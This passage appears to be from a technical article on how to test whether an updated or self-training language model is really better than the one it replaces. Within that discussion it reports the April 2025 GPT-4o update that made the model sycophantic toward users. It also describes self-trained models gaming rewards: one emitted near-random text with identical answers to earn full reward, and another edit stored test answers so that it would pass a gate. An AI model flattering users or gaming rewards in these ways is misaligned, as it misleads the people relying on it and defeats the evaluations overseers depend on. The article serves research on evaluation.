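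A model may also score lower without having lost the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues describe models specialised for programming that might answer a question about a US president and then add code. Including a few worked examples in the prompt partly fixed this. Users who ask the question without those examples would still get the worse answer, so a gate should count it as a loss, but fixing it may take much less work than retraining.

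### Repairs and new errors

Suppose the incumbent answers 9,000 of 10,000 test cases correctly and the candidate answers 9,100 correctly. The candidate might have fixed 100 errors and introduced none, or fixed 400 and introduced 300. Accuracy rises from 90% to 91% either way, but in the second case the candidate fails 300 cases that the incumbent got right.

A case that the incumbent got right and the candidate gets wrong is a negative flip. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced the negative flip rate:

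NFR = cases where the old model is right and the new one is wrong / all cases

In the example it is 300/10,000, or 3%. Some later work divides by the cases the old model got right, which gives 300/9,000, or 3.3%. The two definitions differ much more when the old model is weak, so a limit set for one can't be reused for the other.

Yan and colleagues found that even an update that changes nothing important produces negative flips. They compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but on 10.4% of the test images only one of them was right. Replacing one with the other would therefore introduce errors on about 5.2% of the images and correct errors on as many.

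One remedy penalises the new model during training for departing from the old model's outputs, with six times the weight on images that the old model classified correctly. For a smaller classifier trained twice, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4% and raised the error rate by about 0.2 points. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks lowered the negative flip rate to 1.7%, but running 16 networks for every request usually takes too much computation.

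*MUSCLE* (2024) extended the idea from classification to text generated by language models. It trained a small add-on, called a compatibility adapter, to keep a new version's behaviour closer to the old one's. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined six updates of open models, all of which raised average accuracy. On a set of short programming problems, five of the updated models each failed between 17 and 40 of the 121 to 296 problems that the old version had solved.

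Sheng and Lu also tried keeping the old version as a fallback, sending it the 10% of requests that looked most likely to have regressed. In the three cases they highlight, this caught between 29% and 40% of the negative flips when they used the better warning signal for each case. But the old version also got some of those requests wrong that the new one would have gotten right. Only one case showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on a test of at most 164 problems. Keeping the old version as a fallback is therefore a weak substitute for rejecting a bad candidate.

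Some flips are luck, especially on multiple-choice tests. Suppose every question in the 10,000-case example has four options, and neither version knows the answer to 1,200 of the questions. If each version guesses independently, about 225 of those will go from right to wrong and another 225 from wrong to right. A candidate that had forgotten nothing and learned 133 new answers would then show about 325 repairs and 225 new errors, and its score would rise from 90% to 91%.

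Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of these chance flips, but their formula would remove only about 30 of the 225 here because they assume the new model is no more likely to get a question wrong if the old model had guessed the right answer. Asking each version the same question several times is a more direct check, but it takes several times as much computation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

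An average can also miss a loss that none of the tests cover. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the release path at the time. Engineers tested many small training changes separately, combined them, and then put the combined model through four kinds of check:

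- automatic tests of mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality
- hands-on sessions with experienced staff, known internally as "vibe checks"
- safety tests, which could block a release but concentrated on harm by malicious users
- an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new version

The automatic tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. No release test measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published principles for its models discourage it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions, and it released the model because users had responded well.

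The release finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's initial explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller account, published on 2 May, adds that the update had introduced a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Neither account includes test scores, so outsiders can't check how much each change contributed.

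The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it also relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with users' preferences and usage. Training had pushed the model towards answers that people immediately rate highly, and the test then measured how highly people rated its answers. Including more users would have made the result more precise but no more informative about sycophancy.

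Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases based on indirect measurements or expert judgement even when an A/B test looks good. In effect, this allowed testers' doubts to stop a release, when previously they had been one consideration weighed against the metrics. OpenAI also planned to offer volunteers an early trial in some cases, and said it would announce and explain even minor updates.

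### Which abilities get a veto, and how many

A veto rejects a candidate for losing one ability, however much it gains elsewhere. It suits abilities whose loss no gain can offset, such as refusing to help with a weapon or checking security certificates. Scores for most other abilities can be averaged, because a gate that vetoes every loss can't accept any trade-off, even a very good one.

Protecting an ability also requires a test that can detect its loss. A veto on "helpfulness" based on 50 test cases will mostly reflect noise. If no good automatic test exists, as with sycophancy in April 2025, a person can hold the veto, but the team should decide in advance who that is and what happens when their judgment conflicts with the test results.

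Each added veto is another chance to reject a good candidate by bad luck, as when a Go program must match every one of 20 old versions. If the vetoes are independent and each wrongly rejects with probability *q*, a candidate that has not regressed passes all *k* with probability (1 − *q*)^*k*.

| Number of vetoes | No measured drop allowed (*q* ≈ 50%) | *q* = 5% | *q* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 77% | 95% |
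| 10 | 0.1% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | almost never | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | almost never | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | almost never | 0.6% | 37% |

Related tests tend to fail together, so a real gate will pass somewhat more candidates than this. Even so, ten zero-tolerance vetoes are too many when the abilities they test haven't changed. TFX's sample configuration has up to 24 such vetoes, one for each hour of the day in which trips start. Suppose the 10,000 cases from the earlier example are spread evenly over 24 hours, and the candidate is truly one point better in each hour, with 4% repairs and 3% new errors. It has about an 81% chance of avoiding a measured drop in any given hour, but only about a 0.6% chance of avoiding a drop in every hour.

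The usual answer is to tolerate a small measured loss, but more tolerance also lets more real losses through. Suppose a veto uses 400 test cases, and 7% of answers change between right and wrong in either direction. If the veto is set to reject unchanged abilities 5% of the time, it detects a true 3-point loss about 73% of the time. If it is set to 1%, it detects that loss slightly less than half the time with 400 cases and about 99% of the time with 1,600. The number of vetoes a gate can use therefore depends largely on how many test cases the team can supply for each. Twenty well-tested abilities are practical, but with a hundred, each veto would need a false-rejection rate of about 0.1% to let through 90% of candidates that have lost nothing.

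A team can also put a single limit on the negative flip rate across all cases. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies a similar limit within one model that learns to decline unanswerable questions about images. It vetoes some of the model's new refusals, using a threshold set by how many previously correct answers those refusals would replace on held-out images. For a whole model update, a limit of zero would be too strict, since Yan and colleagues found a negative flip rate of 5% between equally accurate classifiers. A workable limit could start from the negative flip rate between the incumbent and a copy retrained from a different random start. Flips beyond that level are more likely to come from the change itself.

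### Comparing with an older version too

A gate that tolerates small losses can let an ability decline over many releases. If every release may lose up to 1 point and each loses half a point, twenty releases in a row will pass while accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. Also comparing each candidate with a frozen older version catches this, because that comparison shows the accumulated loss. Backward transfer has the same advantage, since it compares accuracy on each task with the network's accuracy when it first learned that task.

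In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive versions of several language models the same instructions for grading how well a passage answers a search query, and compared the grades with human ones. On one set of queries, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash matched the human grade for 48.3% of passages, version 3.7 for 45.0% and version 3.8 for 46.7%. Repeated runs of the same version varied by less than 0.1 points. A gate comparing 3.8 only with 3.7 would record an improvement, but someone still using 3.6 would lose accuracy by switching to 3.8.

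When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini under one set of instructions, 28% of all grades went from right to wrong. With more structured instructions, the figure was 11.5%. If a gate uses a language model as its judge, replacing the judge can therefore change which candidates pass, even if the candidates and the written rule stay the same. A team should keep the old judge until it has checked the new one against human grades.

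Testing against a frozen version roughly doubles the number of comparisons, so it makes most sense before major releases and for abilities where a regression is enough to reject the successor. It is less useful where the task itself changes. A fraud filter from two years ago will do badly on this year's fraud, so beating it proves little. For such tasks, the team should freeze a set of cases whose right answers haven't changed and compare the successor with the frozen version on those.

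Running the frozen old version again on the candidate's test gives a fairer comparison than requiring the candidate to match the best score on record. Luck inflates a record score, just as it inflates the top score in an archive, so an equally good candidate would usually fall short of it. Rerunning the old version also confirms that the version the team would roll back to still works.

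## When a language model trains on its own output

A chatbot's release process includes a test of the candidate model itself, but when a language model trains on its own answers, the check often covers only the training data. The model writes answers, a filter discards the bad ones, and training on the rest produces a new model, which replaces the old one without being compared with it.

A filter of this kind does not test the new model, as an acceptance gate does. Even if every training example is correct, the new model can be worse than the old one, for instance because most of the examples were easy or training went on too long.

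### Filters in place of gates

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) starts with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model, and a set of questions with known answers. In each round, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer to every question. If the answer is wrong, the model tries again with the right answer as a hint. Training uses only the reasoning that ended in the right answer, and it restarts from the original GPT-J each round, so mistakes can pass from one round to the next only through the data.

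In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) ran a similar loop, ReST-EM, on Google's PaLM 2 models. The model gets no hints but makes many more attempts, with 32 at each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 64 at each of 2,342 programming problems. The loop keeps at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems don't dominate the training data.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) describe SPIN in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. It takes questions that already have good human answers, has the current model answer them too, and trains the next model to prefer the human answers, without checking whether any answer is correct. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta have the model grade its own answers. It writes several answers to each prompt, scores each out of five,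 and is trained to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one.

| Method | What the filter removes | Who judges | When the loop stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Reasoning that ends in a wrong answer | An answer key | When accuracy stops rising |
| ReST-EM | Solutions that fail the check | An answer key or test cases | After a preset number of rounds |
| SPIN | Nothing | Nobody, since the human answer always wins | In theory, when the model's answers match the human ones |
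| Self-rewarding | Answers with middling scores | The model itself | After a preset number of rounds |

None of the four methods requires a new model to beat the old one before generating the next round's data. ReST-EM comes closest, because it stops training within each round once validation scores stop improving. Zelikman and colleagues report STaR's best result, which amounts to choosing a version after the loop has finished.

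STaR scored 72.5% on a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times as large. But its filter checks only the final answer, so with five options, reasoning unrelated to the question still passes one time in five. In early trials, Singh and colleagues found that the hints produced many more solutions with a right answer but wrong reasoning, so ReST-EM leaves hints out.

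ReST-EM's results show that, without a gate, a successor can be worse than the model it replaces. In mathematics, the largest model improved from 41.0% after the second round to 41.9% after the third. In programming, however, the second round lowered scores on held-out problems and on a separate benchmark, even though every solution in the training data had passed its test cases. Scores on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the small set of programming problems. A gate that compared the two programming models on held-out problems would have kept the one from the first round.

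SPIN raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average on a public leaderboard from 58.14 to 63.16. The fixed human answers keep the loop from drifting far, but they also limit it, because training pushes the model away from its own answers even when they are better than the human ones.

### How far a model can judge itself

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, study when a model can improve by training on answers it has judged itself. They define the generation-verification gap as the improvement that comes from the judging alone:

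gap = *J*(the model's answers after its own filtering) − *J*(its answers before filtering)

Here *J* is average quality, for example the share of correct answers. Training on the filtered answers teaches the model to write such answers directly, so one round can raise average quality by roughly the size of the gap.

Suppose a model gets 40% of its answers right. When it judges its own answers, it accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers it accepts 32 right and 18 wrong, so 64% of the training data is correct, a gap of 24 points over the model's own accuracy. If it accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero. If wrong answers sounded more convincing and it accepted 70% of them but only 60% of the right ones, the correct share would fall to 36%, and training would make the model worse.

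Filtering here raises the share of correct answers exactly when the model is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. The usual summary, that a model must be better at judging answers than at producing them, is close but not exact. For example, a model that solves 90% of problems and judges like the first model above judges only 79% of answers correctly, yet filtering still raises the correct share to 96%.

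The example also suggests why the gains fade. Suppose the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer, and the new model learns to write exactly the kind of answers the judge accepted. The judge missed the errors in the 36% that are wrong, so it accepts them again in the next round, and the gap is zero although more than a third of the answers are still wrong. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the gap shrank to almost nothing within two or three rounds.

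In a self-rewarding setup, the same model writes and grades the answers, so training changes the judge too. At first this seemed to help. The win rate of Yuan and colleagues' model against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%, and its agreement with human rankings from 79% to 82%. Its answers also more than doubled in length, so some of the gain in win rate may reflect a preference for long answers.

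Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, tried to train the judge as well. Their model compares pairs of its own gradings and learns from the better one. Over four rounds, Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. But the model tended to prefer gradings that gave higher scores, so its scores clustered near the top of the scale. Its agreement with human rankings improved only in the early rounds. Because the judge changes between rounds, its scores from different rounds are not comparable. Freezing one version of the judge makes the scores comparable, but the gate still misses every error that version accepts.

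### Models that write their own problems

All these methods start with a supply of problems or prompts from outside the loop. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead has one model both write and solve small programming tasks. The model proposes a program and an input, Python runs the program, and the output becomes the answer key. The system discards programs that crash, use certain risky packages, or give different outputs on two runs. The model then has to predict an output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples, and Python checks the result.

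*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses two copies of a model and no answer key. A Challenger writes 8,000 mathematics problems, and a Solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, called a pseudo-label because nobody has checked it. A filter keeps the problems on which three to seven of the ten answers match the pseudo-label, and training rewards the Solver for giving that answer.

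A majority vote can be much more accurate than a single answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites an older result in which voting over 40 answers raised a model's score on school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%. The vote can succeed even if the model is usually wrong, as long as its errors are scattered. If 30% of its answers are right and no wrong answer is as common, enough votes will pick the right one. But if 40% of its answers share the same mistake, more votes make that mistake more likely to become the label, and training penalises the right answer.

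Both systems reward the model for writing hard problems, but only in R-Zero do harder problems make the labels less reliable. Absolute Zero's proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver always or never succeeds. However hard the program is, Python still computes the right output. R-Zero's Challenger earns

1 − 2|*p* − ½|

where *p* is the share of the Solver's answers that agree with the majority, minus a penalty for repetitive problems. A unanimous vote earns 0 and an even split earns 1. The Challenger therefore learns to write problems on which the Solver is divided, and those are problems on which its vote is a weaker guide to the truth.

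Code execution works only for tasks that a program can check, and two test runs won't catch every unpredictable program. A program that gives its usual output 90% of the time and a single alternative otherwise would pass 82% of the time. Code execution also checks only the answer, not the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues report that a Llama model trained this way occasionally wrote alarming passages in its reasoning, and nothing in the reward would have discouraged them.

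Absolute Zero updates the model's weights at every step and has no acceptance test. It raised the average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks by 5.7 points for a model with three billion parameters, 10.2 for one with seven billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. A general-purpose model with seven billion parameters lost 1.9 points on one coding benchmark, or about three of its 164 problems, while gaining on the others. A rule that rejected any model with a measured loss would have rejected this one, even though its mathematics average had risen by nearly 11 points.

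### Decline over rounds

Huang and colleagues ran R-Zero for four rounds with Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, and used Google's Gemini to check the pseudo-labels. They also tried a version in which one model plays both roles.

| Round | R-Zero: maths score | R-Zero: correct labels | One model in both roles: maths score | One model in both roles: correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.6 | – | 42.6 | – |
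| 1 | 48.1 | 71% | 47.3 | 63% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% | 47.0 | 47% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 49% | 45.6 | 33% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% | 43.9 | 34% |

In a separate check of the first three rounds, which treated GPT-4o's answers as correct, 79%, 69% and 63% of the labels were right. Accuracy fell regardless of the checker and sample, although the exact percentages varied.

The paper's headline gain of 6.5 points was measured after round three, just before the score dropped in round four. A gate comparing each round's model with the previous one on these benchmarks would have rejected the round-four model. It would have had much weaker evidence for its decisions in rounds two and three, because the score rose by well under a point each time and two of the seven benchmarks had only 30 problems each.

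Bad labels don't fully explain the decline. Models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters had similar label accuracy in every round, yet the smaller one peaked after round one and the larger one after round three. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-generated data also makes a model's output less varied and reinforces its biases.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues report a more complete collapse in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B human-written problems without the answers and rewarded it for agreeing with the majority of its own 32 attempts. When they trained it on 17,398 competition problems, its accuracy on other tests roughly doubled, peaking after about 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed. Each step used 16 problems, so accuracy peaked before the model had seen every problem once.

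The reward rose sharply as accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earned the full reward because all 32 attempts at a problem agreed. A gate based on that reward would have accepted the collapsed model as the best version so far.

Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to avoid the collapse. Training on the easiest third of the problems delayed it considerably. Taking the labels from the original model's votes, which don't change during training, kept training stable and worked about as well as updating the labels. Holding out 1% of the problems, about 174, with their correct answers was enough to show when to stop. Accuracy measured on that many problems has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so it can reveal a collapse but not a gradual decline of a point or two. TTRL-Guard intervenes when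 correct answers start to disappear from the vote. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), safeguards of this kind reduce the problem but still tie the reward to the model's own answers.

Not every loop declines so soon. *MM-Zero* (2026) reports a model for images and text that was still improving in its fifth round. The search agents in *Dr. Zero* (2026) gained little or nothing after the early rounds. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), which uses some human-labelled data, the accuracy of the pseudo-labels rose over three rounds.

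### Model collapse and real data

The loss of variety that Huang and colleagues suspect has a simple statistical cause. A model trained on a finite sample of another model's output has no examples of what the sample leaves out. If a model uses a certain phrase in 1% of its texts, a sample of 200 texts has a 13% chance of missing it. A successor trained only on that sample may never write the phrase, and then no later generation can learn it. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) showed that rare material disappears first and that later generations drift further and further from the original data.

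Those experiments mostly replaced the old data with new output in each generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues kept the real data and all earlier output and added the new output to it. They showed that for linear regression, if each generation's data replaces the last, the error after *n* generations is exactly *n* times the error of the first. If the data accumulates, the error is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*² times that of the first, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

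Keeping real data therefore prevents runaway collapse in this setting, although the training set grows with every generation. It is not a complete protection, because in a related setting, analysed in *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a larger training set from improving the model.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to self-training. An answer key or a Python interpreter adds information that the model's raw output doesn't contain, and Shafayat and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning doesn't directly train the model to copy its own output. Still, some later systems reintroduce human data. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives R-Zero's Challenger a few human examples as it writes problems and trains the Solver on a mix of human and generated problems.

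However, human data doesn't fix every checkpoint. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model from each R-Zero round on human-labelled problems. For Qwen3-4B, the models from rounds one, two and three scored 50.6, 51.3 and 49.6 after this fine-tuning. The round-three model had the highest score of the three before fine-tuning and the lowest after it, so an acceptance test based only on current scores would have chosen the worst starting point. The differences are small, though, and a model twice the size kept improving.

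### Going back to an earlier model

Accept-or-revert rules have begun to appear in this work. *SAGE* (2026) describes one for agents that edit their own written skills, which changes their instructions but not their weights. The rule compares the old and new versions task by task, counts losses more heavily than gains, and keeps an edit only if the gains are statistically reliable. Compared with a greedy gate on the same budget, it cut the regression rate on a mathematics benchmark from 36.5% to 0 and raised the final score from 34.15% to 48.78%. The size of the gain is uncertain because both scores are multiples of 1/41, which suggests a test of 41 problems or a small multiple of that. But SAGE had the highest final score in all 20 combinations of benchmark and language model.

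The closest equivalent for weights comes from *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, in which Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5 models on competitive programming with an automatic code grader. In one run, the seven-billion-parameter model went from solving 25% of problems to 81% within 50 steps, then fell to almost zero by step 200. The tasks hadn't changed, so this was not forgetting in the usual sense. The grader ran the code instead of relying on a vote, so checking answers this way does not by itself prevent collapse.

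Lin then split training into ten stretches of 20 steps and compared several ways of controlling it. One rule starts each stretch from the best checkpoint of the previous stretch and ends it three steps after the point where the previous stretch peaked.

| Training of the 7B model | Problems solved at the end | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Basic reinforcement learning, always continue from the latest weights | 11.8% | Not stated |
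| The same, continue from the best checkpoint | 22.2% | 3 |
| GRPO, a more stable training method, always continue from the latest weights | 20.7% | 5 |
| GRPO, continue from the best checkpoint | 17.0% | 3 |

Returning to the best checkpoint nearly doubled the final score under the basic method, but a better training method did almost as well without it. Combining the two helped in two runs out of three. The third run collapsed near the end, which lowered the average.

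Under both methods, the model solved about 17 percentage points fewer problems at the end of a stretch than at its best within that stretch. A gate that tests only the final weights would often reject the whole stretch, including the earlier improvement, so it needs several checkpoints to choose from. The collapsed run also shows that carrying the best checkpoint forward protects a stretch only if another follows it. After the last stretch, the system still has to compare the final weights with an earlier checkpoint and be able to go back to it.

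## Telling a real gain from noise when the test set is reused

Returning to the checkpoint with the highest score helps only if that checkpoint is also the best model. A self-improving system often has to determine this from a few dozen test cases, which it then reuses in the next round.

### Why a greedy gate keeps finding gains

When two versions answer the same test cases, only the cases that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference in their scores. Suppose the candidate and the incumbent are equally good and disagree on eight of 40 cases. Each disagreement is then a fair coin toss, and the candidate scores higher if it wins at least five. Of the 256 possible sequences of wins and losses, 56 + 28 + 8 + 1 = 93 contain five or more wins, so a greedy gate, which accepts any candidate that scores higher, would accept this one about 36% of the time. Over 30 such rounds, it would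 record about 11 false acceptances as improvements.

A larger test does not lower this rate. With ten times as many cases and 80 disagreements, ties are rarer, and the candidate scores higher about 46% of the time. A larger test does reject more of the clearly worse candidates, but a gate based only on which score is higher will accept up to half of the equally good ones at any test size.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, describe a greedy gate making a more harmful mistake. In the 17th round of one run, the proposer told a program-writing agent to stop once its program would pass the first example in the problem statement. On 40 validation problems, four scores rose and two fell, which raised the average from 60.5% to 64.5%, and the gate accepted the change. This was very weak evidence, because an equally good candidate would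 win at least four of six disagreements 34% of the time. On 300 problems that the gate never used, the average fell from 75.1% to 67.0%. One of those problems asked for the smallest and largest possible number of days off in a Martian year. The new version's program was right for the first example, a year of two weeks, but wrong for the second, a year of two days.

Luck has a larger effect when the proposer makes many candidates and submits the one with the highest score. If 100 candidates are equally good and their scores vary independently, the best score will be about 2.5 standard errors too high on average. For example, if every candidate has a true success rate of 60% and is tested on 100 tasks, the winner will appear to solve about 72%. Choosing the best of three inflates the score by about 0.85 standard errors. The inflation is smaller when candidates are scored on the same test, because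 some of the luck is common to all of them. Scoring the winner again on cases that weren't used to choose it removes the inflation.

### How a reused test gives away its answers

A long run rarely has enough fresh test cases, so the system reuses old ones. Suppose a model guesses the answers to 100 yes/no questions, and each edit reverses its answer to one question chosen at random. A greedy gate keeps the edit if the score rises and otherwise discards it. After 100 edits the score will have risen from about 50 to about 82, and it will eventually reach 100, although the model would still get about 50% of any other yes/no questions right. The proposer never sees the questions or their answers, but each of the gate's decisions reveals the correct answer to one question.

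ZayxShawn connects this problem to 2015 work on adaptive data analysis by Dwork and colleagues and by Blum and Hardt. Once results on a held-out set have guided a long series of choices, the set no longer gives trustworthy estimates, and false discoveries become more common.

The answers leak much faster if the proposer also sees the cases. Gao and colleagues ran a greedy gate for ten rounds, using the same 20 questions to write edits and to decide whether to accept them. The score on those questions rose by 24.4 points. On 100 other questions, the gain peaked at 5.1 points after the first round, and by the tenth the agent scored 2.2 points below its starting level.

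One accepted edit in this experiment stored a question about a Lady Gaga remix album with its correct answer. The agent later retrieved that memory for a question about a South Korean band, because both questions contained the word "album". As a result, the agent read different source passages and missed one that it needed. The edit lowered the average score on the 100 other questions from 54.6% to 48.0%, with scores falling on 13 questions and rising on none.

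The simplest precaution is to use separate tasks for revising a system and for deciding whether to accept the revision. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) describes RSEA, an agent that rewrites its written strategy using one set of tasks and accepts a new version based on another. Without the separate set, the agent scored 100% on the tasks used to select it but 66.7% on a final test of text-based household tasks. With the separate set, it scored 67.3% on the final test, compared with 63.6% with no written strategy. In this experiment, the separate set therefore made the selection score a much more accurate estimate of final performance but barely improved that performance.

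The check made more difference on a simulated shopping site, where every rewrite lowered the score on the separate set. RSEA kept the original agent and scored 0.437, about the same as the original agent's 0.429. Another method, which rewrites its notes as it goes and has no such check, scored 0.136. The two methods also differ in how they write their notes, so the check may not explain the whole gap.

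A separate set still becomes less reliable if the gate uses it in every round. ZayxShawn points out that a larger set only delays this, and that few agents have a steady supply of new labelled cases. The alternative is to require more evidence before accepting a change.

### PACE: evidence as winnings from a bet

ZayxShawn's gate, PACE, uses an e-process, a running measure of evidence that can be checked at any time without raising the chosen error rate. It works like a gambler who starts with a wealth *E* of 1 and, at every disagreement, bets a fraction λ of it on the candidate:

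- if the candidate is right and the incumbent wrong, *E* becomes *E* × (1 + λ)
- if the incumbent is right and the candidate wrong, *E* becomes *E* × (1 − λ)

Cases that both versions get right or both get wrong leave *E* unchanged.

A candidate that is no better than the incumbent wins at most half of the disagreements. The expected wealth after the next bet is then at most

½ × *E*(1 + λ) + ½ × *E*(1 − λ) = *E*

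The gambler cannot expect to gain by betting on a worthless candidate, whatever rule decides when to stop. If many gamblers bet on such a candidate and each stops on reaching 20, their average wealth stays at 1 or below, so at most one in 20 of them can reach 20. In general, the chance that *E* ever reaches 1/α for a worthless candidate is at most α, a result called Ville's inequality. PACE accepts a candidate as soon as *E* reaches 1/α and rejects it if the cases run out first.

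ZayxShawn sets α to 0.05 and λ to 0.5, so the candidate needs a wealth of at least 20 to be accepted. Each win multiplies its wealth by 1.5 and each loss halves it. Eight straight wins are enough, since they bring the wealth to 25.6, but seven bring it only to 17.1. With one early loss, the candidate needs ten wins. In the example with eight disagreements, a candidate that is only as good as the current model would have to win all eight, so its chance of being accepted is 0.4% instead of 36%.

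Small gains often fail this test. A win followed by a loss leaves the gambler with 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the original wealth, so winning slightly more than half of the disagreements is not enough. On a logarithmic scale, evidence grows on average only if the candidate's share of wins *p* satisfies

*p* · ln 1.5 + (1 − *p*) · ln 0.5 > 0

which requires *p* to exceed 63%. The candidate that scored 64 against the incumbent's 60, with ten wins and six losses, would finish with a wealth of 0.90, slightly less than it started with. A candidate that truly wins 55% of disagreements has at most a 16% chance of ever passing, even with unlimited cases.

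A smaller bet can detect smaller gains but takes longer. With λ at 0.2, the break-even point falls to 55%, but even a candidate that wins every comparison needs 17 wins to be accepted. Choosing λ means choosing the size of gain to look for, as in the sequential probability ratio test. Betting half the wealth gives the same likelihood ratio as testing a win rate of 75% against 50%.

### What PACE prevented

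ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models solving school arithmetic problems. Another language model suggested edits to their instructions. In one set of runs, the starting instructions contained a deliberately harmful sentence, so removing it was a real improvement. In the other set, no large improvement was available, and the models' answers varied from one attempt to the next. A change counts as false in the table if it did not raise accuracy on 120 fresh problems.

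| Runs | Gate | Accepted changes per run | False | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentence, 1.5B model | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | +57 |
| | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | +57 |
| Harmful sentence, 3B model | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | +54 |
| | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | +74 |
| No large gain available, 0.5B model | Greedy | 20.7 | 82% | −5 |
| | PACE | 0.3 | 33% | 0 |
| No large gain available, 1.5B model | Greedy | 15.3 | 72% | −3 |
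| | PACE | 0.3 | 33% | −1 |
| No large gain available, 3B model | Greedy | 13.3 | 100% | 0 |
| | PACE | 0.0 | – | 0 |

The greedy gate kept accepting edits when there was little to gain, but most did limited damage. Only the smallest model lost clearly more accuracy than the variation between runs could explain. The 20-point difference for the 3B model with the harmful sentence is also uncertain, because there were five runs and the greedy gate's results had a standard deviation of 30 points.

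A plain paired test with a fixed number of cases avoided false acceptances as well as PACE in the runs with the harmful sentence, and nearly as well in the others. Most of the benefit therefore comes from requiring statistically significant evidence at all. PACE's advantage over the fixed-size test is that it can stop early. For the 1.5B model, it used 1,712 paired problems, compared with 2,080 for the greedy gate.

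The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately. If a run tests 30 worthless candidates, each with the full 5% chance of passing, it will make 1.5 false acceptances on average and has a 79% chance of making at least one. The limit also holds only if a worthless candidate wins disagreements purely by chance. An edit that stores the answers to eight test questions the incumbent gets wrong would win eight disagreements in a row and pass immediately. ZayxShawn's theorem does not cover how reuse affects later candidates, and the experiments only measure what happened.

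### One error budget for the whole run

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test. The designer sets an error budget δ, for example 5%, which limits the chance of accepting a change that is not an improvement at any point in the run. Before the *k*th test, the gate assigns part of this budget, α_*k*, as that test's error limit. The chance of at least one false acceptance cannot exceed the sum of these parts, so it stays within δ. Each test uses up its part whether or not the candidate passes.

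One way to divide the budget is

α_*k* = δ / (*k*(*k* + 1))

These parts add up to δ over an endless series of tests, so the designer doesn't need to know in advance how many there will be. But later candidates face a very strict test. With δ at 5%, the wealth required is 40 in the first test, 2,200 in the tenth and 18,600 in the thirtieth. Betting half the current wealth each time, it takes 10, 19 and 25 straight wins to reach those amounts. If the designer knows there will be 30 tests, splitting δ equally among them would require 16 straight wins in each.

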